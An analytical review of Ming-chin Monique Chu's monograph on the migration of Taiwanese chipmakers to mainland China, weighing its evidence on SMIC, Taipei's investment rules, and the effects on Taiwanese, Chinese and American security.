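# Ming-chin Monique Chu's "The East Asian Computer Chip War": its argument and its reception

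## The book, its subject and how it was researched

*The East Asian Computer Chip War* (Routledge, 2013) is a monograph by Ming-chin Monique Chu, a scholar of international relations. It concerns the movement of Taiwanese semiconductor companies to mainland China, which Chu calls the "sectoral migration", and its effect on the security of Taiwan, China and the United States. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the United States is the island's main military backer. Taiwanese firms that moved money, engineers and production across the Taiwan Strait were therefore investing in the state most likely to attack their own.

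Chu uses the case to ask a wider question about what happens to security between states when companies spread the production of a strategic good over several countries. She starts from the political economist Robert Gilpin, who expected unequal gains from international business to shift the balance of economic and military power over time. She then asks how far the chip industry matters to national power and security; why and how the Taiwanese industry moved, as measured by flows of technology, talent and capital; what the move meant for relations among the three governments; and how much we can learn from the case about globalisation and security in general. She concludes that the move added to China's own chip capability and so created long-term security problems for all three parties, though "in a complex and contingent way".

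Chu took her master's degree and doctorate at Cambridge, taught at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London, and held research posts in Oxford when the book came out. She now works at Southampton and still studies the subject. Her University of Southampton staff page, *Dr Ming-chin Monique Chu*, lists a €78,000 grant for a study of how the same three governments use economic policy to manage their weak points in chip supply. It runs from July 2025 to June 2028.

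### Chipmaking and its military uses

A semiconductor is a material, most often silicon, that conducts electricity better than an insulator but less well than a conductor. The first transistor, a semiconductor amplifier, dates from 1947. A modern integrated circuit, or chip, holds enormous numbers of transistors on one small piece of silicon. The World Trade Organization (WTO) divides chipmaking into design, wafer fabrication, assembly, packaging and testing. Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software. A factory, called a fab, then builds many copies of the circuit at once, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Other plants cut the wafer into separate chips, enclose each in a package with electrical contacts, and test the result. According to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*, the process takes more than 500 separate steps and four to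 six months. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology with a process node, given in nanometres; smaller numbers are more advanced.

One company need not do all of this. A design firm, also called a fabless firm, designs chips but owns no fab. It pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC and UMC in Taiwan and SMIC on the mainland are foundries. A country can therefore be strong at one stage and nearly absent from another. The abstract of Chu's third chapter is a quotation that describes the chip industry as the first to earn the label "global factory".

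Chu described the geography of the chip industry at a round-table in March 2022, which Lin transcribed for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES in *Political economists' views over Russia-Ukraine crisis, China and semiconductors (Part 2)*. American firms lead in design and design software. Manufacturing-equipment makers are based mainly in Europe, America and Japan, while Taiwanese, Korean and Chinese companies dominate manufacturing. The American share of world manufacturing fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2020. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* places most testing in China and South-East Asia, so even a chip designed by an American company and made in a Taiwanese foundry may pass through China before anyone uses it.

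Governments treat the location of this work as a military matter because weapons, sensors and communications all run on chips. Chu cites the strategist Lawrence Freedman, who holds that information technology and "smarter" weapons now shape warfare more than strictly physical assets do, and the economist Raymond Vernon, who traced the view of technology as a security issue to the American performance in the first Gulf War. Chin (2025), in *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain*, counts defence electronics among the many things that depend on older chips, typically of 28 nanometres and above. A fab several generations behind the leaders can therefore still be useful to an army.

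Chips are also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. The abstract of Chu's sixth chapter quotes an unnamed speaker who thinks that a strong commercial chip base helps any country build sophisticated electronics and that "you can't stop that". China has since made the link between civilian and military technology a deliberate policy. ISDP's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion* describes a centralised system in which party, military and government steer civilian capabilities towards defence use.

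Foreign production is not necessarily dangerous. Stephen Brooks, one of the two scholars from whom Chu built her framework, found that the United States stopped trying to be self-sufficient in defence production during the last two decades of the Cold War, and gained in quality and cost. The technological gap between the two superpowers grew partly because the Soviet Union kept its defence production at home. But the offshore semiconductor suppliers that the Pentagon had in mind were in allied countries, namely Japan and the NATO members. In the Taiwanese case, production went to an adversary, so Brooks's favourable finding does not obviously apply.

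### From doctorate to monograph

The book grew out of Chu's doctoral thesis. She was doing fieldwork in 2004, and in Lin's transcript she recalls that Chinese officials "kept talking about" raising the share of China's chip consumption met by domestic suppliers. She therefore knew of Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency in chips a decade before the large state funds of the 2010s.

She gave preliminary findings in the journal *China Perspectives*. According to its abstract, Chu (2008), in *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, first explained what drove the migration and how businesses got round the Taiwanese state's rules against it. She then argued that these profit-driven activities had created strategic problems under four heads:

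- the condition of the industrial base
- the dual-use nature of chips, together with reliance on foreign suppliers for critical ones
- Chinese institutional reforms and perceptions
- risks that the "Taiwan factor" reinforced

The abstract names only Taiwan and the United States as facing these problems, and only technological and defence security as at stake. By 2013 Chu had added China to the insecure parties and made economic security a separate category. With China included, the migration no longer looks like a simple transfer of strength from one side to the other, because China's reliance on Taiwanese firms and foreign technology makes it insecure too.

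A SOAS library record for the monograph dates from February 2010, more than three years before the hardback came out in November 2013. A paperback followed in May 2016. Chu also contributed a shorter treatment, *Semiconductor interconnectivity across the Taiwan Strait* (2013), to a collection on economic ties between Taiwan and China.

The book has seven chapters. Chapter 1 defines globalisation and security, reviews earlier research and sets out the method. Chapter 2 explains why chips matter to a state's economic, technological and defence security. Chapter 3 describes how chip production spread around the world. Chapter 4 covers how policy-makers and senior executives understand the link between China's chip industry and national security, then gives the history of the country's defence and commercial chip producers. Chapter 5 presents the findings on the Taiwanese migration, chapter 6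 discusses its security implications, and chapter 7 concludes. The bibliography is 35 pages long.

### One case and 160 rounds of interviews

Chu studied a single case in depth, which she chose partly because so few others had studied it. Her main evidence comes from elite interviews, meaning interviews with people whose positions give them inside knowledge. In *Impact of globalization on security*, her own summary of the book, Chu counts over 160 rounds of interviews, though the number of people may be lower because one person could sit for several rounds. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in an endorsement of *The East Asian Computer Chip War*, mentions more than 150 interviews, which is compatible with her figure. According to the endorsements, the interviewees included policy-makers and people in the industry in the United States, Taiwan and mainland China. Chu combined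 the interviews with secondary data. The abstract of the 2008 article calls this triangulation, the practice of checking one kind of evidence against another.

Chu also takes what the abstract calls a "widener's approach" to security. Wideners think that security covers economic and technological threats as well as military ones, and that companies and other private actors can create threats as states do. Chu follows the security theorist Barry Buzan in holding that a precise definition of security is best left to each case. For the chip industry, she divides security into three components. Economic security means competitiveness in world markets with rising incomes at home, plus enough independence to resist foreign coercion. Technological security concerns the technological assets of a nation or a firm, including how people perceive them. Defence security, the traditional idea, means that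 a state protects its territory with its armed forces and alliances.

Chu widens the concept of security cautiously. She counts more kinds of threat to the state, and more actors who can pose them, but it is still mostly the state that has to be secure. She defines economic security in the terms of Realism, the school that explains world politics by the competition of states for power, and she values a strong economy as a direct contribution to national power. She describes her definition of defence security as military-centric and state-centric. Technological security is a partial exception, since it extends to firms. A broader approach might have considered the security of the engineers who moved or the workers who stayed behind. The narrower choice is easy to defend in a study of Taiwan, because Taiwan's economy is one of its few sources of power and other states can use it to put pressure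 on the island.

Jonathan Kirshner, one of the two scholars behind Chu's framework, had argued that globalisation affects security in three ways: it changes the capacity and autonomy of the state relative to non-state actors, it affects the balance of power, and it alters the nature of conflict. Chu's introduction includes all three and puts a fourth before them, that globalisation changes the "agency and scope" of security, meaning who creates threats and in what fields. The chip case makes a distinct contribution to this fourth point because the agents were companies seeking profit, and in many instances they acted against their own government's rules.

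Interviews suit that kind of subject because they can reveal motives that documents omit. UMC's chief executive told Chu that the company had put a foundry in Singapore because many of its customers feared a war across the Strait, a reason that would not have appeared in a set of accounts. Interviews can also reveal the channels of the migration. A firm that breaks a rule on investing in China has good reason to keep that out of its filings, so the people involved may be the only source, although they too have reasons to be guarded or to make their conduct look better than it was. What officials in Taipei, Beijing or Washington told an interviewer is direct evidence of whether they felt threatened.

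Interviews are weaker evidence that the officials were right. An official may sincerely fear that an enemy could hide a malicious change in a chip, and that fear may shape policy, even if no one has ever made such a chip. Interviews are weakest on secret military programmes. Few people know what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, received from commercial chip firms, and those who do are unlikely to tell a foreign academic. The dual-use argument fills part of this gap by inference. If commercial capability helps military capability, then contributing to the first also contributes to the second, though this doesn't show by how much. Chu evidently saw room for more work here, since she returned to the subject ten years later. The abstract of *China's defence semiconductor industrial base in an age of globalisation* (Chu 2024) reports a flow of resources from Taiwan to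 Chinese counterparts with links to the PLA.

Her fourth question, about globalisation and security in general, is also hard to answer with this research design. One case can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is, and a definition of security tailored to the chip industry is hard to apply to shipbuilding or pharmaceuticals. She fairly concedes this with the phrase "complex and contingent", which is also close to the conclusion about trade and war that Edward Mansfield and Brian Pollins had already drawn from a volume of studies in 2003.

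These methods are least able to establish what would have happened without the Taiwanese chipmakers. The abstract of Chu's fifth chapter is a quotation, again from an unnamed speaker, saying that China would hardly have a chip industry without Taiwan and that the Chinese "really should be grateful". The speaker seems to know the business, so the testimony deserves weight, but it is still a guess, and anyone who took part in the migration would be tempted to rate its importance highly. China had been working on chips since the 1950s, at first with Soviet support, and in the 1990s the state put money into domestic fabs through its 908 project, as the Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry* recounts. In 2000 Beijing rewrote its incentives to attract foreign chipmakers of any nationality. If the Taiwanese had stayed at home, others might have come, the state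 might have spent more, or the industry might have grown more slowly. Choosing among these possibilities would require comparisons, for instance with American, Japanese or European chipmakers that invested in China in the same years, or with branches of the industry that Taiwanese firms left alone.

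## Did Taiwanese firms build China's chip industry?

Chu calls mainland China's chip sector "chronically weak" and argues that the Taiwanese migration did a great deal to develop it. Yinug (2009), in *Challenges to Foreign Investment in High-Tech Semiconductor Production in China*, reports that at the end of the 1990s, after several decades of state plans, Chinese chipmakers were generations behind the leaders and met only about 15 per cent of domestic demand. Fuller (2016), in *Playing the China Card*, writes that Taiwan's personal computer makers were turning the mainland into their main manufacturing base in the same period, but that for Taiwan's chipmakers it was still undeveloped, despite some recent moves in Shanghai.

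The value of chips produced by mainland fabs then rose from $1.0 billion in 2003 to $4.1 billion in 2008, according to figures collected by Yinug, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission. Taiwanese money and engineers were arriving in those years, so Chu's claim is plausible. But Beijing had also opened the industry to all other foreign investors in 2000, so the timing alone cannot show who was responsible for the growth.

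### Why the chipmakers wanted to go

China attracted Taiwanese chipmakers mainly because of its customers. Yang and Hung (2003) report in *Taiwan's Dilemma Across the Strait* that the Chinese market for consumer-electronics chips reached $7.1 billion in 2001 and that imports supplied more than 90 per cent of it. Morris Chang, the chairman of TSMC, expected the Chinese chip market to grow by 20 per cent a year for two decades, and believed that a company had to make wafers on the mainland to sell there. Taiwanese producers of motherboards, monitors and desktop computers had already moved there. By one estimate, Shanghai alone had more than 80 design firms, each of which needed a foundry.

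Costs also favoured China. Building a fab in Shanghai cost 35 per cent less than in Taiwan, water cost 60 per cent less and bulk gases 30 per cent less. Beijing added tax relief through Circular 18, which set out new terms for chipmakers in June 2000. According to Yinug, a qualifying manufacturer paid no corporate income tax for five years from its first profitable year and half the normal rate for the next five. It also paid neither import duty nor the 17 per cent value-added tax on imported machinery. Both foreign and Chinese companies were eligible.

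Taiwan was in recession. In March 2002 its economics minister said publicly that 30 per cent of the island's wafer-making facilities stood idle, and argued that moving them would therefore cause no job losses. A foundry with an old production line and no orders could use the equipment again on the mainland.

### Taipei's rules and the ways round them

Taiwan's government had tried to prevent this. Its "no haste, be patient" policy, which dated from 1996, capped each mainland investment at $50 million and barred companies from making a range of high-technology goods there, including chips. The cap alone would have ruled out a modern fab. Grace Semiconductor, a venture that broke ground in Shanghai around this time, had a budget of $1.63 billion.

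Companies found several ways around the restrictions. According to Yang and Hung, many sent money through third countries and subsidiaries. Grace raised capital from investors in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, some of whom had strong ties to Taiwan and experience there. UMC sold used production lines for 8-inch wafers, and many in the industry believed the lines would end up in a mainland venture that UMC had not disclosed. Pan recalls in *How this leading Taiwanese chip guru made an astonishing U-turn* that UMC's founder, Robert Tsao, was one of the Taiwanese chip magnates who put money and technology into the mainland. Engineers didn't need such arrangements because they could resign and take a job in Shanghai.

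Evasion was evidently common. In August 2001, a conference on the economy convened by President Chen Shui-bian recommended, among other things, letting companies that had already invested without permission regularize their investments. It also laid the groundwork for a new policy, "active opening, effective management", and for a fierce argument about chips that lasted until April 2002.

Tsai Ing-wen, then head of the government's mainland affairs council, compared lifting the ban to releasing two tigers, which would eat the rabbits in China and then come back for the Taiwanese ones. In March 2002 an engineers' association led a protest of nearly 1,000 people. Taiwan's labour council warned of 18,000 lost jobs by 2005 if new plants did not make up for them. Business leaders replied that competitors would take the Chinese market if Taiwanese firms stayed away.

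At the end of March 2002, Premier Yu Shyi-kun announced that the government would partially lift its ban. A company could make chips on 8-inch wafers in China only after it had reached volume production on 12-inch wafers in Taiwan, and officials expected to allow three 8-inch fabs there by 2005. Wafer size was a rough measure of how modern a plant was. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so it yields more chips, but old plants cannot easily convert because the newer machines need higher ceilings. Taipei wanted to keep a lead of at least five years. It also tried to pass a law to stop skilled engineers from working for Chinese companies, but most of Taiwan's information-technology firms objected strongly.

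Little production moved to China by the authorised route. Yinug found that TSMC was the only Taiwanese company with a working fab on the mainland at the end of 2007. The plant opened in 2004, used 8-inch wafers and made chips at 180 to 350 nanometres, well behind the leading edge. Its sales in 2006 were $160 million, about 5 per cent of the value of chips produced in China that year. Two other Taiwanese chipmakers, ProMOS and Powerchip, were still building or planning theirs. Chu's claim therefore depends on migration beyond the fabs that Taiwanese companies owned openly.

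Taiwan's restrictions on moving the later stages of chip production to China seem to have been only partly effective. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2006) defended the government for refusing to let testing and packaging firms move to China, and credited that refusal for the full order books of Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision Industries. Yet Yinug lists assembly and test facilities in China set up by Siliconware in 2002 and by Advanced Semiconductor Engineering in 2004. Either the companies had found a permitted form of investment or the restrictions were weaker than the editorial suggested.

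### SMIC, a Chinese company with Taiwanese roots

Chu opens her fifth chapter with a quotation from a speaker who says that the Taiwanese took money, people and management skills across the Strait. People and management skills barely show up in investment statistics, and a company can receive both without having a Taiwanese owner. *The East Asian Computer Chip War* combines company case studies with studies of whole sectors. SMIC, which became the mainland's largest foundry, is the most useful company for testing the book's first claim.

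Richard Chang, who was born in China, educated in Taiwan and trained in the United States, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. Taiwan's government later penalised him for this. SMIC was partly state-owned, but it followed TSMC's business model and recruited many Taiwanese engineers. The recruitment soon led to lawsuits. Yang and Hung recount an early allegation that a former TSMC employee had passed plant schematics, and possibly the recipes for TSMC's manufacturing process, to SMIC. SMIC denied it, and TSMC sued the employee, who by then worked at SMIC. TSMC later brought trade-secret suits against SMIC itself, which the companies settled in 2005 for $175 million.

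The size of that settlement suggests that TSMC's knowledge was valuable to SMIC, but a settlement does not prove that the allegations were true or show how much of SMIC's process came from Taiwan. SMIC's technical record is better evidence. According to Yinug, by mid-2008 SMIC was making chips at 65 nanometres, one generation behind the most advanced process then in use, while every other major Chinese chipmaker was using technology 10 to 15 years behind the leading edge.

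Yinug stresses that domestic companies, not foreign ones, made most of China's chips, with 71 per cent of output in 2008. But that figure includes SMIC, which alone made 33 per cent. Without it, the domestic share falls to 38 per cent. Taiwan cannot take all the credit for SMIC, because the Chinese state and foreign suppliers contributed to it too. Still, a Taiwanese-educated founder started the company and Taiwanese engineers helped to run it, so its third of the country's production supports Chu's argument far better than TSMC's small plant does.

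Local governments' behaviour supports the same conclusion. From 2005, some of them paid for fabs and hired a chip company to run the plants for a fee and a share of the profits. Chengdu did this with an 8-inch plant and Wuhan with a 12-inch one, and both hired SMIC. These governments had capital but lacked people who could run a fab, the kind of people the migration had brought.

### How large an industry?

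Even if China's chip industry owed a great deal to Taiwan, it was still small in 2008, with less than 2 per cent of world production by value. Each of the world's 19 largest chip companies had a larger share than all producers in China combined, and Intel's share was more than eight times China's.

China's chip industry still lagged when Chu's book appeared. In *Why Does China Still Play a Limited Role in Semiconductor Innovation?*, Ernst (2013) calculated that the gap between China's chip consumption and production had grown from $5.7 billion in 1999 to $100.5 billion in 2011. China was also far behind in fabrication and design and had a weak stock of essential patents. Ernst, an economist at the East-West Center in Honolulu, blamed a split between two strategies. The state wanted Chinese companies to own their technology, while the companies learned fastest by buying what they needed abroad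 and hiring people who had worked there. Government research funding and procurement favoured state-owned enterprises and neglected small private ones.

These figures do not refute Chu, because they measure the industry's size and her claim is about where its growth came from. The gap widened partly because China was assembling so many phones and computers, often in foreign-owned factories. But Ernst does show that "build" is too strong a word if it suggests an industry that could meet China's own demand, since China still imported most of its advanced chips more than a decade after the migration began.

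Foundry sales support a similar judgement. Around 2003, TSMC and UMC together held about two-thirds of the world foundry market. In 2014 they held 63.6 per cent and SMIC held 4.2 per cent, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan vs. the "Red Supply Chain"*. TSMC's revenue was almost 13 times SMIC's, which had shrunk by 4.8 per cent during the year. A consultant and an industry analyst told AmCham Taiwan that the mainland was short of skilled people, and the consultant thought the shortage was worst among senior technical staff. The Taiwanese who moved had helped to make SMIC a competent follower, but without bringing over the depth of talent that kept TSMC in front.

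Design firms are a harder case for Chu. China had roughly 500 of them in 2008, but none ranked among the world's 50 largest. By 2014 nine did, and Chinese design firms had raised their share of world sales from 5 per cent in 2010 to 9 per cent, half the Taiwanese share. The leaders, HiSilicon and Spreadtrum, grew by selling chips to Chinese makers of cheap smartphones. Spreadtrum's chief executive told Ernst that ready access to design tools, fabrication services and open-source phone software let Chinese companies work around their weaknesses. A design firm can get all of these from abroad. If a foundry in Taiwan makes its chips, Taiwan has contributed to the firm's success without any migration. So design, the fastest-growing part of the Chinese industry in those years, may have owed less to the migration than the foundries did.

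### Would others have come instead?

Taiwanese businesspeople who wanted the ban lifted argued that Taiwan had no monopoly on 8-inch technology, so if Taiwanese companies stayed at home, manufacturers from other countries would go to China, according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2002) that disputed this argument. If the argument were right, the migration would have mattered much less, since China would have got its fabs anyway.

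The claim that Taiwanese firms built China's chip industry looks mostly wrong for wafer fabrication. The incentives of 2000 were open to all, and China became the world's largest chip market in 2005, yet only two foreign-owned fabs were running there at the end of 2007. One was TSMC's. The other was a joint venture between Hynix of South Korea and the European company STMicroelectronics, which opened in June 2006 and still outsold TSMC's plant that year. Intel was building a fab in Dalian but did not expect to start production until 2010. Yinug attributes foreign chipmakers' reluctance to build in China to weak protection of intellectual property there and to American and Taiwanese controls on exports and investment. These companies did not want to lose their closely guarded designs and processes. The Taiwanese engineers who went to SMIC did not have to weigh that risk, because they took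 their know-how with them.

Assembly, packaging and testing depended less on Taiwanese firms. AMD, Intel, Samsung, Toshiba, Micron and several others opened plants for this work in China between 2001 and 2008. Of the 17 foreign companies that Yinug names as examples, only two were Taiwanese. This part of the industry, which one Chinese industry official said made up 40 to 50 per cent of the country's chip production, would almost certainly have grown without Taiwan.

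### Chinese institutions

Another possible objection is that China's own institutions deserve the credit, and the history of policy gives this some support. Before 2000 the Chinese government owned chip companies outright or through joint ventures, made their main decisions and heavily restricted foreign investment. Afterwards it accepted private companies, took only passive minority stakes and encouraged venture capital. Richard Chang probably could not have founded SMIC under the old system, however many Taiwanese engineers had been willing to come.

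Institutions cannot be the whole explanation either. The reforms applied across the country, but only SMIC came within a generation of the leaders by 2008. Beijing also modelled many of the new policies on Taiwan's, so the institutional cause is itself partly Taiwanese in origin, though copying a policy does not require anyone to move. Ernst's complaints about procurement, weak intellectual property rights and rivalry between government bodies also concern Chinese institutions, and these problems help to explain why the industry stayed small.

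More plausibly, the reforms and the migration depended on each other. The state supplied permission, land and much of the money, while people from Taiwan supplied experience of running a foundry for outside customers. When two causes are both necessary, there is no good way to assign each a percentage of the result, but one can still ask how much slower the industry would have grown without one of them.

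### Why UMC went to Singapore

Much of the Taiwanese industry's investment never reached China. UMC's largest foreign project of the period was a wafer plant in Singapore. President Chen visited the company in December 2000 and backed its plan for the $3.6 billion plant (Taiwan's Office of the President, *President Chen Tours United Microelectronics Corp*, 2000). That was 72 times the cap on a single mainland investment. Work began the following April on a fab for 12-inch wafers, with the German chipmaker Infineon and a Singaporean state investor as minority partners (UMC, 2001). Taipei was not yet willing to allow even 8-inch production on the mainland.

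UMC's chief executive told Chu that the reason was customers' fear of a war, which is good evidence that politics limited the migration. But a war would threaten fabs in Taiwan as well as in China, so this fear explains why UMC built outside Taiwan at least as well as it explains why UMC avoided the mainland. Taiwanese law also already barred such a plant from the mainland, whatever the customers thought.

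UMC's later conduct suggests that the law constrained it more than the fear of war did. In November 2014 it announced that it would put $1.35 billion into a 12-inch fab in Xiamen, a mainland city directly across the Strait, together with the city government and a Fujian electronics group. The plan still needed approval from Taipei, and the fab's 40- or 55-nanometre process was older than the 20- and 28-nanometre technology then driving TSMC's growth. But the fear of war remained. UMC's annual report still listed plants in Singapore and Japan among its "countermeasures" when Fortune (2023) wrote about foreign companies' worries over Taiwan, and in 2025 the company preferred Singapore to offers from the Middle East, according to TrendForce's *UMC Shrugs Off Middle East Expansion; Calls Intel's 12nm Project a Must-Win* (2025). UMC was willing to put older technology on the mainland, but it kept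 other capacity away from the Strait.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Personnel records would help most. If researchers knew where each Chinese fab's engineers and managers had worked before, and when the fab reached each process node, they could compare plants with many Taiwanese staff to those with few. Hua Hong NEC, a Shanghai chipmaker with a Japanese partner, would make a natural comparison with SMIC. Both qualified for the eased export procedures that Washington announced in 2007, so they do not explain why SMIC was so far ahead a year later, though a larger subsidy might.

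The comparison therefore needs figures for what central and local governments spent on each plant, including land, loans and the fabs that cities built for SMIC to manage. If SMIC's lead disappeared after adjusting for this spending, the case for crediting the Chinese state would be much stronger. If SMIC still led, Taiwanese experience would be the most likely remaining explanation.

The other gap concerns ownership. Taiwanese companies sent capital through third countries to hide it from Taipei, so official figures understate Taiwan's share and may credit the money to the country where the holding company was registered. Tracing the final owners would correct this and show whether companies such as Grace were really multinational ventures or largely Taiwanese ones.

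## Did the migration make Taiwan, China and the United States less secure?

Chu thinks that it did. In her summary of the book, Chu examines four kinds of insecurity:

- economic insecurity
- concern that a stronger Chinese chip industry would help to modernise the PLA and shift the balance of power towards Beijing
- technological insecurity, both from a narrowing gap between China and its rivals and from the possibility of sabotaged chips
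- fear that a country dependent on foreign suppliers could lose its access to critical chips

Most of this is about the future, as Chu's words "concerns", "prospect" and "fear" show. Some of the fears were much better founded than others.

### The Pentagon's worry and Chu's reply

American defence advisers were studying the military's dependence on foreign chips long before Taiwanese engineers moved to Shanghai. The Defense Science Board advises the Secretary of Defense, though its opinions are not official policy. Its *Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) described the military's dependence on foreign sources as modest. The board was far more alarmed in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), where it wrote that the departure of chipmaking from the United States would have looked like "a major triumph of an adversary nation's strategy" if Americans had not done so much to cause it themselves.

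The board argued that foreign governments offered tax breaks, subsidies and cheap capital, while American chip companies, under pressure from investors, gave up their own fabs and paid foundries in East Asia instead. It expected research to follow production abroad, because process engineers and chip designers have to work closely together at the leading edge. The American military would eventually lose its technical lead and its supply of trustworthy chips. The Pentagon couldn't use its purchases to prevent this, because its share of the chip market had dropped from 7 per cent in the 1970s to 1 or 2 per cent.

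This argument is Realist because it treats the location of industry as a contest between states, in which America's loss is a rival's gain. Chu considered such claims by the Pentagon unexamined. In a 2014 book chapter, published the year after the monograph, she accepted that the Taiwanese migration might help modernise the PLA and shift the balance of power. But she argued that spreading production across the Strait had made all the key players vulnerable, and in a more complex way than the Pentagon had suggested.

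### Economic loss

Taiwan seemed to have the most to lose economically. The fear was hollowing out, in which an economy loses its industrial base as production moves abroad. If fabs moved to the mainland, suppliers and engineers might follow, and then research, leaving Taiwan with less income and fewer means of resisting pressure from Beijing. Companies with expensive plants in China might also hesitate to support a Taiwanese government that Beijing disliked.

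Taiwan's chip industry did not hollow out. TSMC and UMC held nearly the same share of the foundry market in 2014 as they had around 2003. Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, cites an American government estimate that Taiwan has about 21 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity and makes around 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which process data. Taipei's restrictions may be part of the reason, because they kept the newest production at home while the migration was at its height. But many people and a lot of money got past the restrictions and Taiwan still kept its lead, so the migration that took place cannot have damaged the industry as a whole very much. It may still have hurt particular workers and suppliers.

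The United States was losing its share of production. The Defense Science Board expected the world to have 59 fabs for 12-inch wafers by the end of 2005, with only 16 of them in America. That would leave the country with less than a quarter of advanced capacity for the first time. But Taiwan then had about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity, and China had 8 per cent. Most of the foundry work that left America had therefore gone to Taiwan, a friendly supplier, and the migration across the Strait can explain very little of the American decline. The migration mattered to Washington mainly because it suggested that the work might go to China next.

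### From civilian fabs to the PLA

The military argument depends on four claims: that Taiwanese resources improved Chinese chipmakers, that those chipmakers or their customers supplied the PLA, that the chips made some weapon or military system better than it would otherwise have been, and that the improvement was large enough to affect the balance of power. SMIC's record supports the first claim, but the evidence for the others is weaker.

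Chu makes her boldest claim about the migration's effect on security in a Journal of Strategic Studies article, published online in February 2023 and in print in 2024. She traces resources from Taiwan to Chinese chip organisations with links to the PLA, and concludes that these resources improved the PLA's capabilities, including its ability to attack with sabotaged chips. The summary of her 2013 book had raised the contribution to Chinese military power only as a concern about the future.

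Research on China's defence sector makes the second step more believable. ISDP (2026) found that civilian firms led the chip industry's technical progress between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, when most of the migration that Chu studied took place. Chipmaking in China had begun in a state-run defence industry that supplied the PLA. During this period, the defence establishment was becoming a demanding customer that often bought from civilian suppliers, and the PLA's modernisation depended increasingly on their progress. A Taiwanese engineer who improved a commercial foundry could therefore help the PLA without ever dealing with it.

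The same history is also a reason for caution, because for decades China was bad at moving technology between its civilian and military organisations. Under Mao, research institutes, factories and military users had little contact with one another, and the links were still limited in the 1980s and early 1990s. The PLA's gains from the migration must have depended on how well China improved these links, as well as on what the Taiwanese brought. ISDP treats the absorption of foreign technology as one of several influences, along with civilian demand and state policy. It describes the chip industry as rising in parallel with the modernisation of the armed forces, which is a weaker claim than Chu's that one improved the other. It also doubts that Beijing's present policy of military-civil fusion will necessarily overcome the industry's technical bottlenecks.

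Much of the public evidence is about relationships between organisations. DigiChina's *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China's Semiconductor Industry* calls the Chinese chip designer Cambricon's relationship with the military "opaque", although one of its biggest clients was Sugon, a supercomputer maker with defence ties. *Star Hostage* (2025) describes considerable movement of engineers and support staff between TSMC's mainland plants and Chinese-owned fabs, some of which serve organisations under sanctions. It adds that such movement is normal among technology companies. Know-how could reach the PLA through these connections, but they don't show that it improved a weapon. A company can also sell to a defence customer without selling anything that goes into a weapon.

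A case from 2021 comes closer. Nakashima and Shih (2021) reported in The Washington Post article *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* that a supercomputer at a secretive Chinese test centre was simulating the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles. Phytium, a Chinese firm, had designed the computer's chips with American software, and a Taiwanese factory had made them. This trade was legal. A PLA major general ran the centre, according to a copy of the article at the University of Colorado (2021). The reporters relied on public documents and on former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous.

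TSMC, the manufacturer, told the newspaper that it was not aware of any of its products being intended for military use, Taiwan News reported. Taiwan's economics minister said much the same of Taiwanese chips in general, "to the best of our knowledge", according to the Taipei Times (2021). These denials don't really contradict the story, since a foundry may not know what its customer's customer does with a general-purpose processor. After Washington put Phytium on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, TSMC stopped making the company's chips, though the law did not require it to. The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* attributes TSMC's decision to political appearances, and says only that some of the chips were "likely" in computers used to design weapons.

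Even if every detail of the Phytium story is right, nobody has shown how much the simulations improved a missile, or whether the test centre could have managed with other processors. The chips also came from a fab in Taiwan, so Phytium could have bought them even if no Taiwanese chipmaker had moved to the mainland. The case is good evidence that cross-Strait business can help the PLA, which is the wider subject of Chu's later article, but it provides little evidence about the effects of the migration.

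A gain for the PLA also doesn't necessarily shift the balance of power, because that depends on what the other side gained. Liu cites an American study which found that TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter and for secure communications networks. In remarks to The Washington Post that CCAS reproduced, Si-fu Ou, a researcher at a think tank that Taiwan's defence ministry co-founded, said that the armed forces of both the United States and China end up using TSMC's chips. Showing that the balance moved towards Beijing would require comparing the two gains, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without classified information.

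### The narrowing gap and hardware Trojans

A narrower technology gap can hurt the United States even if China never catches up. American strategy relied on having better sensors and faster information processing than any opponent, which required better chips. The Defense Science Board complained in 2005 that export controls had become too weak to protect this lead. A voluntary arrangement had replaced the strict Cold War regime in 1996, and other members had rejected American requests to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The board wanted a separate understanding with Taiwan.

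The gap narrowed, but unevenly. SMIC came close to the leaders, while the other big Chinese chipmakers stayed far behind. TSMC later took much newer technology to the mainland than Taipei would have allowed in 2002. *Star Hostage* notes that TSMC's Nanjing plant began making 16-nanometre chips in mid-2018 and is among the most advanced in China. The risk to Taiwan was commercial as well as military, because a competent Chinese foundry could take customers from Taiwanese firms.

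The other technological risk is the hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip. Chu calls the use of such changes in information warfare "chipping". An enemy with access to any of the companies that handle a chip might alter it so that it fails or malfunctions at a critical moment. According to the Defense Science Board, neither electrical testing nor taking chips apart could reliably detect tampering. The migration would increase the danger by putting more of the world's chipmaking under Chinese jurisdiction.

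There was little public evidence that anyone had done this. Cohen (2007) told the US Congress that studies by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, had found "plausible instances" of real threats to the integrity of chips, but Cohen could not describe them in public. Cohen also pointed to how often the industry finds counterfeit chips. Counterfeits are evidence that dishonest suppliers can get parts into the supply chain for money, but not that a government has sabotaged any. Chu claims that Taiwanese resources improved the PLA's ability to mount such attacks, but China could have that ability without having used it.

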